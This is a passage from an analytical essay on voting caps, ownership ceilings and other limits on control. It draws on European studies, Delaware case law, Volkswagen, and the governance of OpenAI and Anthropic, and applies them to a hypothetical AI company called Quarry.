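Voting caps are uncommon in Europe but not extremely rare. The European Commission ordered an outside study, *Report on the Proportionality Principle in the European Union* (2007), which examined 464 listed companies in 16 countries and surveyed institutional investors worldwide. The table shows how many of the companies used each device and how investors rated it, with ratings weighted by the money each investor managed. In a pyramid, an owner controls one company that controls another. The golden shares in the table belong to governments.

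| Device | Companies, out of 464 | Investors' rating, from +1 (very positive) to −1 (very negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid | 83 | −0.57 |
| Shares with multiple votes | 75 | −0.55 |
| Voting ceiling | 34 | −0.53 |
| Golden share or similar state right | 25 | −0.64 |
| Ownership ceiling | 17 | −0.50 |

Voting ceilings were most common in Spain, where 29% of the companies had one, usually at 5% to 10%. The strictest, at the Danish bank Jyske, limited each shareholder to about 0.07% of the votes. One Finnish company set its limit at 80%, too high to prevent a single shareholder from controlling it. Ownership ceilings were most common among Italian companies, especially banks, which used a law that let them set limits as low as 0.5%.

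Of the 34 companies with voting ceilings, 32 were large and only two had listed recently, so founders and early investors seldom chose a ceiling when they took a company public. They may have thought it would lower the share price, or may have wanted to keep their own votes.

Investors disliked caps almost as much as shares with multiple votes, even though a cap limits a dominant shareholder's power and multiple votes increase it. One explanation is that both make takeovers harder. About 80% of the investors who answered said they would expect a discount on the shares of a company with any of the devices in the survey, mainly because they would miss out on a possible takeover premium. Of the 146 who were asked how large the discount should be, most said between 10% and 30% of the share price.

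Those figures cover all the devices together and record what investors said they wanted rather than what they paid, so they do not measure what a cap costs. In practice investors were more flexible, and only 14 refused outright to buy shares in companies with such devices. Fund managers who earn money when a bidder arrives also have their own reason to dislike anything that deters bidders. The company's customers, staff or the public may see a lost takeover differently.

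### Do limits on control lower a company's value?

Most research on this question concerns arrangements that give a holder more votes than its stake would normally carry, whereas a cap gives it fewer. *One Share, One Vote* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) reviewed studies of three such arrangements, namely dual-class shares, pyramids and cross-holdings (companies owning shares in each other). These studies are only indirect evidence about caps, because removing ordinary votes need not increase a company's value even if extra votes reduce it.

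The Commission's report, in its summary of the review, counts 13 recent studies that compared a controlling holder's excess votes with the market value of the other shareholders' stock. Eight found a negative relationship, two found a positive one and three found none. Seven other studies looked at how share prices responded when companies changed their structure. After an increase in disproportionate control, prices fell in two studies, rose in four and did not respond in one.

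Lin (2017), in *Controlling Controlling-Minority Shareholders*, also reads the later evidence as mixed, although more of the studies link extra votes to lower company value. Lin adds that the lower value may come from controllers enriching themselves rather than from poor supervision of managers. If so, a cap on a dominant holder would reduce self-enrichment but also deprive the company of a competent supervisor.

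Even a consistent pattern would not prove that voting rules cause low value. Companies choose their own rules, as Adams and Ferreira emphasise, and their reasons may also affect what their shares are worth. A founder with an exceptional product can insist on extra votes because investors are eager to buy, which would make unequal votes look good for value. They would look harmful if the companies studied were mostly declining businesses whose families insisted on extra votes for fear of losing control. Researchers can compare companies of similar size and industry, but they cannot observe every reason a company had for choosing its rules.

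The share price also leaves out part of a company's value. If a founder takes $10 billion in private benefits, the outside shares are worth less, but some of that value has gone to the founder rather than been destroyed. Investors who foresee this pay less for their shares at the start and may then earn a normal return, so later returns can look healthy while the founder takes money every year.

American takeover laws provide better evidence about cause, because they give managers protection that their own companies did not choose. According to the Commission's summary, studies of changes in these laws consistently found that productivity fell when managers had more protection. This is probably the most relevant result for caps, which protect managers in a similar way. But a cap would also break up large shareholdings, which the laws did not do, and employees may have gained some of what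 shareholders lost under the laws.

### Concentrated ownership or unequal votes?

A shareholder can have power out of proportion to its investment even when every share has one vote. Eklund and Poulsen (2010), in *One Share-One Vote*, tried to separate this effect from that of dual-class shares and similar devices, using ownership records from 1996 to 1999 for 2,868 companies in 13 European countries.

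The Shapley-Shubik index, like the Banzhaf index, measures power by how often a holder's votes decide the result, but it adds holders to a coalition one at a time, in every possible order. If three shareholders have 45%, 35% and 20% of the votes, any two form a majority, so each has an index of one third. The largest holder's share of the power is therefore about 0.74 times its share of the investment.

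Now suppose the largest holder keeps its 45% of the stock but has 70% of the votes because some of its shares carry ten votes each. It can win alone, so its index rises to 1 and its power per unit of investment to 2.22. Eklund and Poulsen attribute 0.73 of this ratio to the distribution of ownership and 1.49 to the unequal votes.

In companies without such devices, the largest holder had an average of 1.36 units of power per unit invested. In companies with them, the average was 2.83, of which 1.58 came from the devices. Surprisingly, the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets had a much stronger negative relationship with the part due to the distribution of ownership than with the part due to unequal votes.

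The relationship between disproportionate power and company value was weaker where shareholders had stronger legal protection, scored from 0 to 5 in the study. At a score of 3, an extra unit of disproportionate power from ownership was associated with a market-to-book ratio about 0.08 lower, or roughly 7% of the average. An extra unit from unequal votes was associated with almost no change. Return on assets, a measure of profitability, was also more strongly related to disproportionate power from ownership than from unequal votes.

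Eklund and Poulsen suggest that an even distribution of ownership is better for value, which would support caps, but their measure doesn't show this directly. A holder with 51% of the stock has complete control and a ratio of control to ownership of almost 2, while a holder with 90% has a ratio of only 1.1. A low ratio can mean either that many people share a company or that one person owns nearly all of it. A change of one unit is also large for the part of the ratio due to ownership, so the gap between the two results may be smaller in practice than it looks.

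Caps would also put a company outside the range of the study's data. With one vote per share, Quarry's founder has a Shapley-Shubik index of about 39% on a 30% investment. That is a power-to-investment ratio of 1.3, close to the European average. Under a hard cap of ten votes, the index falls to 14% and the ratio to 0.5. Dual-class shares and pyramids normally increase the largest holder's power, so the study provides little evidence about a rule that cuts it by nearly two-thirds.

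### Nestlé and the price of a closed share

The Swiss food company Nestlé removed a limit on ownership in 1988, when it opened its registered shares to foreigners. Comparing a company's share price before and after such a change avoids the differences between companies, but the price can move because more investors may buy the shares, without any change in how well managers run the company.

Burkart and Lee describe a 1995 model by Stulz and Wasserfallen in which a limit on foreign ownership lets a company charge foreign investors more for its stock. If foreigners are eager to invest but may buy only certain shares, those shares can trade at a premium. Stulz and Wasserfallen's evidence from Switzerland supported the model, and other researchers have found companies whose non-voting shares cost more than their voting shares for this reason.

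A hypothetical company has 60 registered shares that only locals may buy, at $100 each, and 40 open shares at $150 each, for a total of $12,000. If it lets foreigners buy both kinds and all 100 shares settle at $120, the registered shares gain 20% and the open ones lose 20%, but the company is still worth $12,000. A jump in the price of Nestlé's registered shares would therefore not by itself show that the old limit had protected bad managers. Even a rise in the combined value of all its shares could come from wider demand, a greater chance of a takeover or both.

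### OpenAI in November 2023

All these studies are about shareholders and managers, but OpenAI's board crisis suggests that other parties may have the most power over an AI company. At the time, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. The board answered to no shareholders and had no duty to maximise profit, so on paper it was better protected from investors than any voting cap could make it.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to resign in large numbers, and Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, promised them all jobs. Microsoft was also central to the negotiations over Altman's return. The board reinstated him within days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left.

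*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains the outcome through "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers who are hard to replace and also own a claim on the company's future profits. An ordinary shareholder who disagrees with the board can vote or sell, but OpenAI's staff could stop the research and Microsoft could cut off its servers. Altman had once told an interviewer that losing those servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

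Employees and Microsoft both had money at stake. Outside investors were backing away from deals to buy employees' shares, and some considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. When a sale of employees' shares went ahead in February 2024, it valued the company at $80 billion, almost three times its valuation a year earlier. Microsoft's own share price fell after the news of Altman's dismissal.

The chapter builds on a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who coined the term "amoral drift" for the way companies lose their social aims. In their theory, a bidder offers shareholders a high price and plans to raise profits by abandoning the company's principles. Each small shareholder knows its decision will hardly affect the result, so it feels little responsibility and sells. Managers who fear such a bid may abandon the principles first. An ownership ceiling would prevent this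 by stopping the bidder from buying the company. It would not have stopped OpenAI's staff or Microsoft, because they did not need a takeover or a vote.

*Amoral Drift* acknowledges that its account of motives is partly speculation. Employees may have supported Altman because they admired him or thought the board had treated him unfairly. The financial motive was also more complicated than a wish to protect their shares, because their OpenAI stock might have lost most of its value if many of them had left for Microsoft. The threat to leave may have worked because no one, including the employees, wanted it carried out.

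The case is stronger evidence about power than about motives. The directors had a clear right to dismiss the chief executive and did so, but they could not make the decision last. The same could happen at a company that caps its shareholders' votes, even if everyone accepts its board as legitimate.

### Computing suppliers and lenders

A voting cap would not weaken the cloud supplier's threat to switch off Quarry's servers. The threat may matter more under a cap, because no other shareholder could assemble a large voting bloc to resist the supplier's demands.

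A charter binds people as shareholders, so limits on a supplier belong mainly in the supply contract. Quarry could require the supplier to give a year's notice before ending service, and forbid it to suspend service because of a change in Quarry's chief executive or directors. Quarry could also buy from two suppliers, although that may cost more and leave it with less computing power when chips are scarce. The charter can require independent directors to approve any contract under which one supplier would provide more than, say, half of the company's computing power.

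Burkart and Lee note that lenders acquire control rights when a borrower fails to pay or breaks a covenant, a promise in the loan agreement about how the borrower will behave. Until then, a lender may have no say in the company.

Suppose Quarry borrows $200 billion to build data centres and promises to keep at least $20 billion in cash. If its cash falls to $19 billion, the lenders may be able to demand early repayment even though Quarry has not missed a payment. They could agree to wait in return for higher interest, the sale of a data centre or a new chief executive. If they asked for a new chief executive, they would influence a choice that shareholders normally make through the board, without buying a share or casting a vote.

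A loan agreement could also protect the existing managers. If it lets lenders demand repayment of the $200 billion whenever shareholders replace most of the board, shareholders who vote for new directors risk bankrupting the company. A voting cap already makes managers harder to remove, and this clause would add to the difficulty. A charter that limits control should therefore forbid the company from agreeing to such a clause without shareholder approval.

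### Staff, passwords and governments

Anti-collusion clauses have little effect on employees. If 30 engineers who own stock agree how to vote, the company can count them as one holder, but an agreement to resign together is not about votes, so the clause does not cover it. A court might well refuse to enforce a clause broad enough to cover joint resignations, because it would punish people for changing jobs.

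Some employees have more direct control because they can operate the systems. A chief executive dismissed by the board may still be able to use the company's computers until someone cancels their access. A manager who can copy a model or lock others out of a data centre may be able to bargain with the board even after losing their job.

An AI company can reduce this risk by requiring two people from separate departments to approve access to its most valuable models, and by letting the board's own security officer cancel anyone's access. Encrypting the models, as MacAskill suggests for his international project, would reduce the risk further. These measures spread control over the technology itself, but they also slow urgent work and give each key holder some power to obstruct.

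A government may have all of these kinds of influence at once, as a customer, lender, regulator and owner. Golden shares give it a formal role without a large investment. A 10% cap would not have changed the Hungarian government's powers over the telephone company Magyar Telekom, for example. According to the Commission's study, the government's single golden share let it appoint board members, veto shareholders' decisions, approve certain transactions in advance and restrict who could buy the company's stock.

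Burkart and Lee warn that golden shares may serve either the public or the politicians who use them. They cite research suggesting that these shares need not harm other investors, partly because a government with a stake in a company may be more willing to rescue it. However, a company that expects a rescue may take greater risks. If an AI company gives a government a golden share, the charter should list the exact decisions the share covers, since a general right to protect the national interest could extend to almost anything.

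### Directors whom the managers did not choose

Caps are safer if somebody other than the managers nominates the directors. When no shareholder can win an election alone, whoever chooses the candidates has much of the power, because scattered shareholders usually have no candidates of their own. A charter could have a committee of independent directors make the nominations. However, those directors may owe their seats to the managers, in which case each new list of candidates can reproduce the old board.

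Dutch companies show how a body that looks independent can end up protecting the board. Burkart and Lee report that some sold special shares, with powers such as nominating directors, to foundations run by people friendly to management or by the directors themselves. In other companies, a foundation owned the ordinary shares and sold investors certificates that carried the dividends. Investors could ask for permission to vote, but the foundation cast the votes of everyone who did not ask. This was meant to stop a small group from taking over a poorly attended meeting, but it could leave most of the votes with people close to the managers.

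Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a stronger claim to independence, because it elects a majority of the board and its trustees choose their own successors. But the trustees also need supervision. *Amoral Drift* reports that Anthropic's board appointed the first five trustees, that they serve one-year terms, and that two had left and not been replaced by early 2025. According to Anthropic's lawyers, the company can sue the trustees, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. *Amoral Drift* argues that this probably wouldn't protect safety, because shareholders might sue trustees who damage the business but have little reason to sue trustees who allow a dangerous and profitable product.

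Research on foundation-owned companies gives only general guidance. Some studies cited in the chapter suggest that foundations keep to their purpose better when their directors are separate from the company's managers. Others suggest that these companies do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves almost as owners. One-year terms may discourage that attitude, but they also make it easier to replace a poor trustee.

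A capped company could let shareholders nominate candidates themselves. Quarry's rules might allow any five holders to propose a candidate, and require the company to pay for sending every candidate's statement to all shareholders. The anti-collusion clause would have to exempt the talks needed to find those five holders, because otherwise they could lose their votes for arranging a nomination. The JKX case suggests that an independent official should apply the clause during the election.

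Elections must also be able to remove directors. At Fermi, two directors who failed to get enough support in October 2026 stayed in their seats. A better rule would give each seat to the candidate with the most votes cast and require a defeated director to leave at once. With a hard cap of ten votes at Quarry, the three largest holders have 30 of the 75 votes. If everyone voted, challengers backed by all three would still need eight small holders to win, which is difficult but possible. Requiring 70% of all outstanding votes would make their chances nearly hopeless.

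### Removing the chief executive

Better elections help only if the board can act between them. A charter could let a simple majority of the independent directors dismiss the chief executive, and bar the chief executive and anyone who reports to them from voting on the dismissal. It could also give shareholders an annual vote of confidence in the chief executive. If most votes cast were against the chief executive, the independent directors would have 60 days to appoint a replacement or publish their reasons for refusing.

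A vote of no confidence in an executive would be simpler for scattered shareholders than a contest for several board seats, because they would not need to find candidates or agree on a plan. But a cloud supplier or rival with ten votes could campaign against an executive who refused a bad deal, and poor turnout would make its ten votes count for more. To limit this risk, the charter might require the owners of at least half the shares to take part for the vote to count.

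OpenAI's board didn't lack the power to dismiss its chief executive. It lacked the means to keep the company together afterwards. A capped company can prepare for that before it has a dispute:

- The board can choose an interim chief executive each year and make sure that person knows the main customers, lenders and suppliers.
- The supply contract can guarantee computing power for a year after any change of leadership.
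- Planned sales of employees' shares can continue under an independent administrator.
- The directors can agree in advance how they will explain a dismissal to staff without revealing confidential information.

The supply contract might also bar the supplier from hiring large numbers of the company's staff during a crisis. That would have greatly weakened Microsoft's job offer. But agreements that restrict job changes can harm workers and may be unlawful, and a determined group could still join another employer. Good preparation would give a board time to defend its decision, but it could not save a decision that nearly all the staff rejected.

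### Paying people without giving them a reason to rush

*Amoral Drift* suggests changing what superstakeholders stand to gain. Start-ups pay staff and suppliers in stock because they have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them. Salaried employees prefer a stable company, because they may lose their jobs if a gamble fails and get no bonus if it succeeds. An employee who owns stock gains from a successful gamble and so has more reason to favour it.

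One remedy is to make part of the stock depend on safety. Quarry could promise an engineer 1,000 stock units after three years, but deliver 1,200 if it met its safety goals and 600 if it had a serious accident. Someone has to define an accident and decide whether one has happened. If the managers decide, they control everyone's pay, including their own, so an outside body such as Anthropic's trust would be better, according to the chapter. Three years is also too short to account for a danger that may appear after ten, but few engineers would wait ten years for their pay.

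Another proposal is to raise money through debt with terms that penalize a company for abandoning its mission. One kind of bond needs no repayment if the company meets its social goals. Another pays low interest but converts into stock if the company gives them up. If the second kind converted into 25 new shares at Quarry, the existing holders' stake would fall from 100% to 80%. Staff and suppliers who own stock would then lose money by pushing the company to abandon its goals.

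The new shares would also have to fit within the ownership ceiling. A single lender who received all 25 would own 20% of Quarry and could breach a 15% limit as soon as the penalty applied. Quarry could avoid this by selling the bonds to many lenders. Finding them would be harder, because they must accept a poor return for as long as the company behaves well. *Amoral Drift* doubts that enough investors would do so to pay for advanced AI. It would be simpler for a company with large revenues to pay more of its staff's wages in cash, but rivals that offer stock may then hire away the people it most needs.

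## How the limits are changed, waived or overridden

If a lender's bonds gave it more of Quarry AI than the ownership cap allowed, the company could also raise the cap or exempt the lender. Limits on control can end in several ways, each requiring the consent of different people, so a drafter who blocks one may leave an easier one open.

### Amending the charter

*Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc* (Laster, 2024) sets out the two steps a Delaware company must take to amend its charter. The board first approves the amendment and recommends it to the shareholders, who then vote on it. Shareholders therefore can't repeal a cap that the directors want to keep, even if every shareholder opposes it. They would first have to elect new directors while the cap is still in force. Directors also have a reason to block repeal, because a cap makes them harder to remove.

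The shareholder vote on a charter amendment normally requires a majority of all outstanding votes. A class of stock also votes separately if the amendment would harm its powers or special rights. The charter can require a supermajority, and under section 242 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, removing that requirement takes the same supermajority. The requirement should cover a cap's definitions and penalties as well as its percentage. If a 75% vote is needed only to change the figure in a 10% cap, a bare majority could redefine "holder" so that nobody exceeds it.

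A voting cap that applies to every shareholder vote also applies to a vote to repeal it. At Quarry, a hard cap of ten votes leaves the founder, the cloud supplier and the state fund with 30 of the 75 usable votes together, and the 45 small holders with the rest. The table compares four rules for the repeal vote. It is based on Laster's view in the Bumble case that a cap reduces the total number of votes.

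| Rule for repealing the cap | Votes needed | Small holders the three large ones must win over | Fewest holders who can block repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap suspended, simple majority | 51 of 100 | None | 3 |
| Cap applies, simple majority | 38 of 75 | 8 | 11 |
| Cap applies, 75% majority | 57 of 75 | 27 | 2 |
| Cap applies, simple majority plus a separate majority of small holders | 38 of 75, including 23 of the 45 small holders | 23 | 11 |

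Suspending the cap for the vote on its repeal would defeat its purpose, because the three holders it restrains could then repeal it together. Under the 75% rule, any two of them can block repeal. The supplier and the fund might well do so, since the cap makes each of them decisive about four times as often as one vote per share would. Repeal also fails if fewer than 27 small holders vote, even if every ballot supports it.

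The separate vote gives small holders a veto without giving one to any pair of large holders. But the founder could try to pack the group by putting single shares in friends' names, so the charter should count those shares as the founder's. A drafter could also require the consent of an outside body, such as a trust or a regulator. That body needs rules for appointing and removing its members.

A high threshold for changing the ceiling does harm when the ceiling turns out to be wrong. Suppose Quarry has a 15% ceiling and is running out of money, and the only investor willing to rescue it wants 25% of the stock. If too few small shareholders vote, the company could fail even though nearly everyone who votes wants to raise the ceiling. One remedy is to make the ceiling expire after ten years unless a simple majority renews it, much as Intelsat's founders agreed at the start to renegotiate their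 votes. Another is to let a simple majority move the ceiling between 10% and 25% but require a supermajority to abolish it.

### Waivers and new classes of stock

A waiver leaves the charter unchanged, so directors can grant one without a shareholder vote if the charter gives them that power. Section 203, Delaware's takeover rule, similarly lets directors exempt a buyer by approving its large purchase in advance. Directors can also waive a limit by not enforcing it. CCSB's board left its voting cap unenforced for 18 years, then enforced it against an opponent.

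The charter could require independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders to approve any waiver. It could also require the company to publish each waiver, give it an end date, and offer the same terms to any shareholder in the same position. Intercontinental Exchange goes further by requiring the US Securities and Exchange Commission to approve exemptions from its voting cap. These conditions would slow a rescue, but less than a charter amendment would.

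Issuing new stock can defeat a cap more completely. Many American charters let directors create preferred stock and set its votes without asking shareholders again. If Quarry's cap covered only common stock, the board could issue one preferred share with 76 votes to a friendly investor, who would have 76 of 151 votes, just over half. The cap should cover votes from every class, including future classes, and any new class with more than one vote per share should need shareholders' approval.

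Anthropic went public with five classes of stock, three of which carry no claim on its profits, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A single new share, the Class F share, has 50.1% of the vote. Each founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still help to direct that vote.

Investors often accept such terms. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. The gap suggests that a founder with a promising company has little need to offer investors a cap. It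 doesn't show that unequal votes raised returns, because stronger companies may have been better able to demand them.

### Mergers, asset sales and moves to another state

Quarry's directors could avoid a 75% vote on amendments by merging the company into a shell company with an ordinary charter. Shareholders would exchange their shares for shares in the shell, and the limits would no longer apply. A Delaware merger normally needs only approval by the board and a majority of the outstanding votes, which is 38 votes at Quarry. The voting cap would still apply to that vote, but the 75% threshold would apply only if the charter extended it to mergers.

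In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), Avatex's preferred shareholders had a separate vote on changes that harmed their rights, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Delaware Supreme Court held that this wording gave them a vote on a merger that would eliminate the charter containing their rights. Without it, a right to vote on amendments may not cover a merger that has the same effect.

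Moving the company to another state also replaces its charter. Until 2022, a Delaware company needed every shareholder's consent to convert directly into a company of another state, but a majority of the outstanding votes is now enough by default. The new charter can leave out the cap, and the new state's courts need not follow the Delaware cases that upheld such caps. Courts may not help a minority that objects. In 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court deferred to directors who had approved TripAdvisor's move to Nevada, although shareholders complained that the move would give the directors and the controlling shareholder more protection from lawsuits.

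Directors might get around the limits without changing the company, by moving its valuable assets elsewhere. Delaware requires a shareholder vote on a sale of all or substantially all of a company's assets, but the board can usually approve smaller sales alone. Quarry could sell one important AI model to an affiliate of its founder and keep most of its data centres and all its voting rules. The protected list should therefore include transfers of the most important models and computing sites, as well as mergers, conversions and dissolution. The drawback is that an urgent but harmless sale would have to wait for a vote.

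### Changes at a public listing

When a company lists its shares, early investors' preferred stock usually converts into common stock, ending the separate votes and board seats they negotiated. If those votes protected an ownership ceiling, the ceiling could become easier to repeal just when the company most needs it. The charter should transfer the protection to a share class or body that will still exist after the listing.

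An earlier Anthropic charter, from March 2025, contained a right of this kind. Certain board decisions could require the consent of either a director elected by preferred shareholders or at least 61% of all directors. On a board of seven, 61% means five directors, so four directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could not have made those decisions alone. The rule applied only while the preferred shareholders could elect that director, so an ordinary conversion of preferred stock would have removed this limit on the trust.

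The list of decisions it covered was in a separate investors' agreement. Delaware courts and lawmakers have disagreed about how much power such an agreement can give.

### Private agreements that override the board

In a 2024 case about the investment bank Moelis, Laster ruled that a company could not use a private contract to give its founder a large part of the board's authority. Delaware law puts the board in charge unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise, and Moelis's charter did not grant the founder those powers.

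N-able, a software company, tried to connect a contract with its controlling shareholders to its charter. Its parent, SolarWinds, spun it off in 2021 under the control of two private equity firms, Silver Lake and Thoma Bravo. Before the listing, the firms had N-able sign an agreement that let them nominate directors and required their consent to many decisions, including hiring or dismissing the chief executive, changing the size of the board, borrowing more than $300 million and making acquisitions worth more than $150 million. The consent rights would last while the firms together held at least 30% of the stock, so they could sell much of their stake and still block these decisions.

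Parts of N-able's charter were "subject to" this agreement, and the company argued that those words made the contract part of the charter. Laster disagreed. A company must file its charter with the state, where anyone can read it, and shareholders have a right to vote on changes to it. If a contract became part of the charter, the company and its favoured investors could rewrite it between themselves without the other shareholders' vote. A charter's terms may depend on outside facts, as a cap depends on how many shares someone owns, but an outside agreement cannot become part of the charter.

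Delaware's lawmakers had already responded to the Moelis decision when Laster ruled. In 2024 they passed Section 122(18), which lets a company promise not to take specified actions, or not to take them without a particular person's consent. It did not apply to lawsuits already under way, including the one against N-able. New agreements no longer need the link to the charter that N-able attempted.

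The change makes a voting cap easier to bypass. Quarry's founder could accept a limit of ten votes and then sign a contract with the company that requires the founder's approval to replace the chief executive. The directors would have to agree, but no other shareholder would get a vote, so the contract would need less approval than any charter amendment.

The charter can prevent this, because under the statute Laster quotes, a governance agreement is unenforceable to the extent that it conflicts with the charter. Quarry's charter could therefore forbid contracts that give any shareholder a veto over appointments or other board decisions. The ban needs exceptions for ordinary lenders and suppliers, who often ask for consent rights, but the exceptions should not cover a lender that is also a large shareholder and wants to choose the chief executive.

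### Volkswagen and the European rules

A new law can remove a cap that shareholders have no power to remove, or protect one that they dislike. Volkswagen's cap came from a 1960 German law that no shareholder majority could repeal. The law limited each shareholder to 20% of the votes and required a majority of more than 80% for decisions that normally needed 75% in Germany. It also let the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony each appoint two members of the supervisory board while they held shares.

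The European Court of Justice ruled against Germany in 2007 over its rules for Volkswagen, in *Commission v Germany* (Case C-112/05). Major decisions required an 80% majority, so Lower Saxony could block them with its stake of about 20%. A voting cap also prevented a larger investor from gaining votes in proportion to its stake. The court found that the two rules together could discourage investors from other member states, and so restricted the free movement of capital. It also ruled against the federal and state governments' right to appoint board members.

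Germany removed the cap and the appointment rights but kept the 80% rule. The European Commission sued again and asked for fines. In 2013 the court rejected the claim in Case C-95/12, because its first judgment had ruled against the combination of the cap and the 80% rule. Repealing a cap can therefore leave much of a blocking arrangement in place, as it did when Lower Saxony kept its veto.

The first judgment is a weaker precedent against a cap that shareholders choose, because the court distinguished between a company's freedom to adopt a cap and a legislature's decision to impose one on a particular company. An AI company that wrote its own cap would be better placed to defend it than one whose host government had imposed the cap to preserve public control.

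Germany's 1998 company law reform had meanwhile banned voting caps at listed companies. Existing caps ended in June 2000, but Volkswagen's special law stayed in place. Unlisted companies can still have caps. A German AI start-up could therefore adopt one but would have to replace it before going public.

In Spain, a 2010 law banned voting caps at listed companies from July 2011. At the time, the construction group ACS was seeking more influence at the power company Iberdrola, whose cap limited it to 10% of the votes. A new government allowed caps again in 2012, but they normally cease to apply if a takeover bidder acquires at least 70% of the voting capital.

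The European Union's 2004 Takeover Directive contains a similar rule, often called the breakthrough rule. Voting caps do not apply when shareholders decide whether to permit defences against a bid. If the bidder then reaches 75% of the voting capital, the caps also do not apply at the first meeting it calls to change the charter or replace directors. Member states may decline to impose the rule, and most have, but they must let companies adopt it.

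At Quarry, a bidder with 75 shares would cast ten of 35 votes under the hard cap if nobody else exceeded the limit, but under the breakthrough rule it would cast 75 of 100 and could abolish the cap. The breakthrough rule would therefore preserve some of the takeover threat that a cap normally removes. It would also let a rich enough buyer take sole control, so a company trying to prevent control by any one party would want a further condition, such as an independent trust's approval.

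### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's shareholders can override its trust, and critics have long disagreed about how much protection that leaves. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the company's outside lawyers, describes a body of experts that would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* adds that the trustees have no financial interest in the company and can remove the directors they select.

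*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust under terms that Anthropic had not published. It argued that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

The March 2025 charter suggests that calling the trust "powerless" is too strong. One outside reader interpreted the charter as allowing two ways to override the trust. The first required 85% of the voting stock. The second required 75% of the founders' shares, half of the preferred stock from the first funding round and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. Holders of slightly more than 15% of the voting stock could block the first route. If seven founders had equal numbers of founder shares, any two could block the second. A dissatisfied investor could not have overridden the trust alone, but the trust would have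 struggled against founders and investors acting together.

The listing in November 2026 changed who could unite against the trust. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can now overrule it together. Employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on special matters and no right to profits. The number each employee receives depends almost entirely on how many ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. Staff who have given up more money therefore have more say, which may reduce the financial pressure on the trust but does little to protect it from staff who admire the founders and trust their judgement.

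The trust's majority on the board is also qualified. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority, but he answers only "kinda" when asking whether the trust really elects one. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that, after the listing, the trust directly elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person.

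Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the founders are expected to control the committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president. If the committee withholds consent, the trust can rely on only three of the seven votes. The founders may therefore be able to stop the trust from choosing a majority without gathering the votes needed to overrule it.

They can't easily amend the rest of the charter alone, however. The Class F share could supply a majority for ordinary amendments, but the board would have to propose them first, unless another clause bypasses it. The four directors linked to the trust could refuse to propose them if they acted independently.

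The founders' control ends when their Class F share disappears. Lichtenberg reports that this happens once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date. After the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so about a third of the board will come up for election each year. That would slow a hostile buyer, but also shareholders who wanted to correct a bad board.

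The prospectus also allows for the trust losing its share. Reuters reports that directors would still have to follow Anthropic's public benefit rules even if someone not bound by its mission obtained that share. Without the trust to enforce it, this duty would be weaker protection than an independent power to dismiss the directors, because people who disagree about an AI model's benefits can all claim to be following it.

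### OpenAI's profit limit

In its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI ended a cap on investor returns that had once distinguished it from its rivals. It had introduced the cap in 2019, when it created a business under its nonprofit and limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and any profit beyond the investors' limits would go to the nonprofit. Although the cap didn't restrict votes, it was meant to keep investors' interests from taking over the mission.

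In October 2025, OpenAI turned that business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock and no limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the stock and kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors. Investors had to accept the exchange, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, negotiated conditions before allowing it.

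This outside veto preserved some of the nonprofit's control, which a body answerable to investors might have given up, but it did not save the profit limit. An attorney general has no stake in OpenAI's share price, but must still decide which promises to defend and which to trade away. A charter that gives an outsider a veto should therefore state which rules are negotiable.

The agreement may change again. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) in June that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it, should the company's structure make it hard to get a good IPO price. OpenAI later delayed its listing in favour of private funding, so it can put off the question of changing the agreement, but public investors may raise it when the company next tries to list.

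### The Ben & Jerry's risk

Fried's prediction comes from a broader argument against locking investors out. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) study "guardians", people whom investors cannot remove and who may sacrifice profit for a company's mission. Critics usually worry that guardians will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, harming both investors and the mission.

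The main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the brand and its social mission, while Unilever controlled finances and operations. The two sides settled their disputes privately for about 20 years.

In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company selling its ice cream in Israel. They believed the sales conflicted with Ben & Jerry's mission. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed in the United States and Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

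In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, so the directors, who had tried to stop the sales, no longer could. Unilever separated its ice cream business from the rest of the company in 2025.

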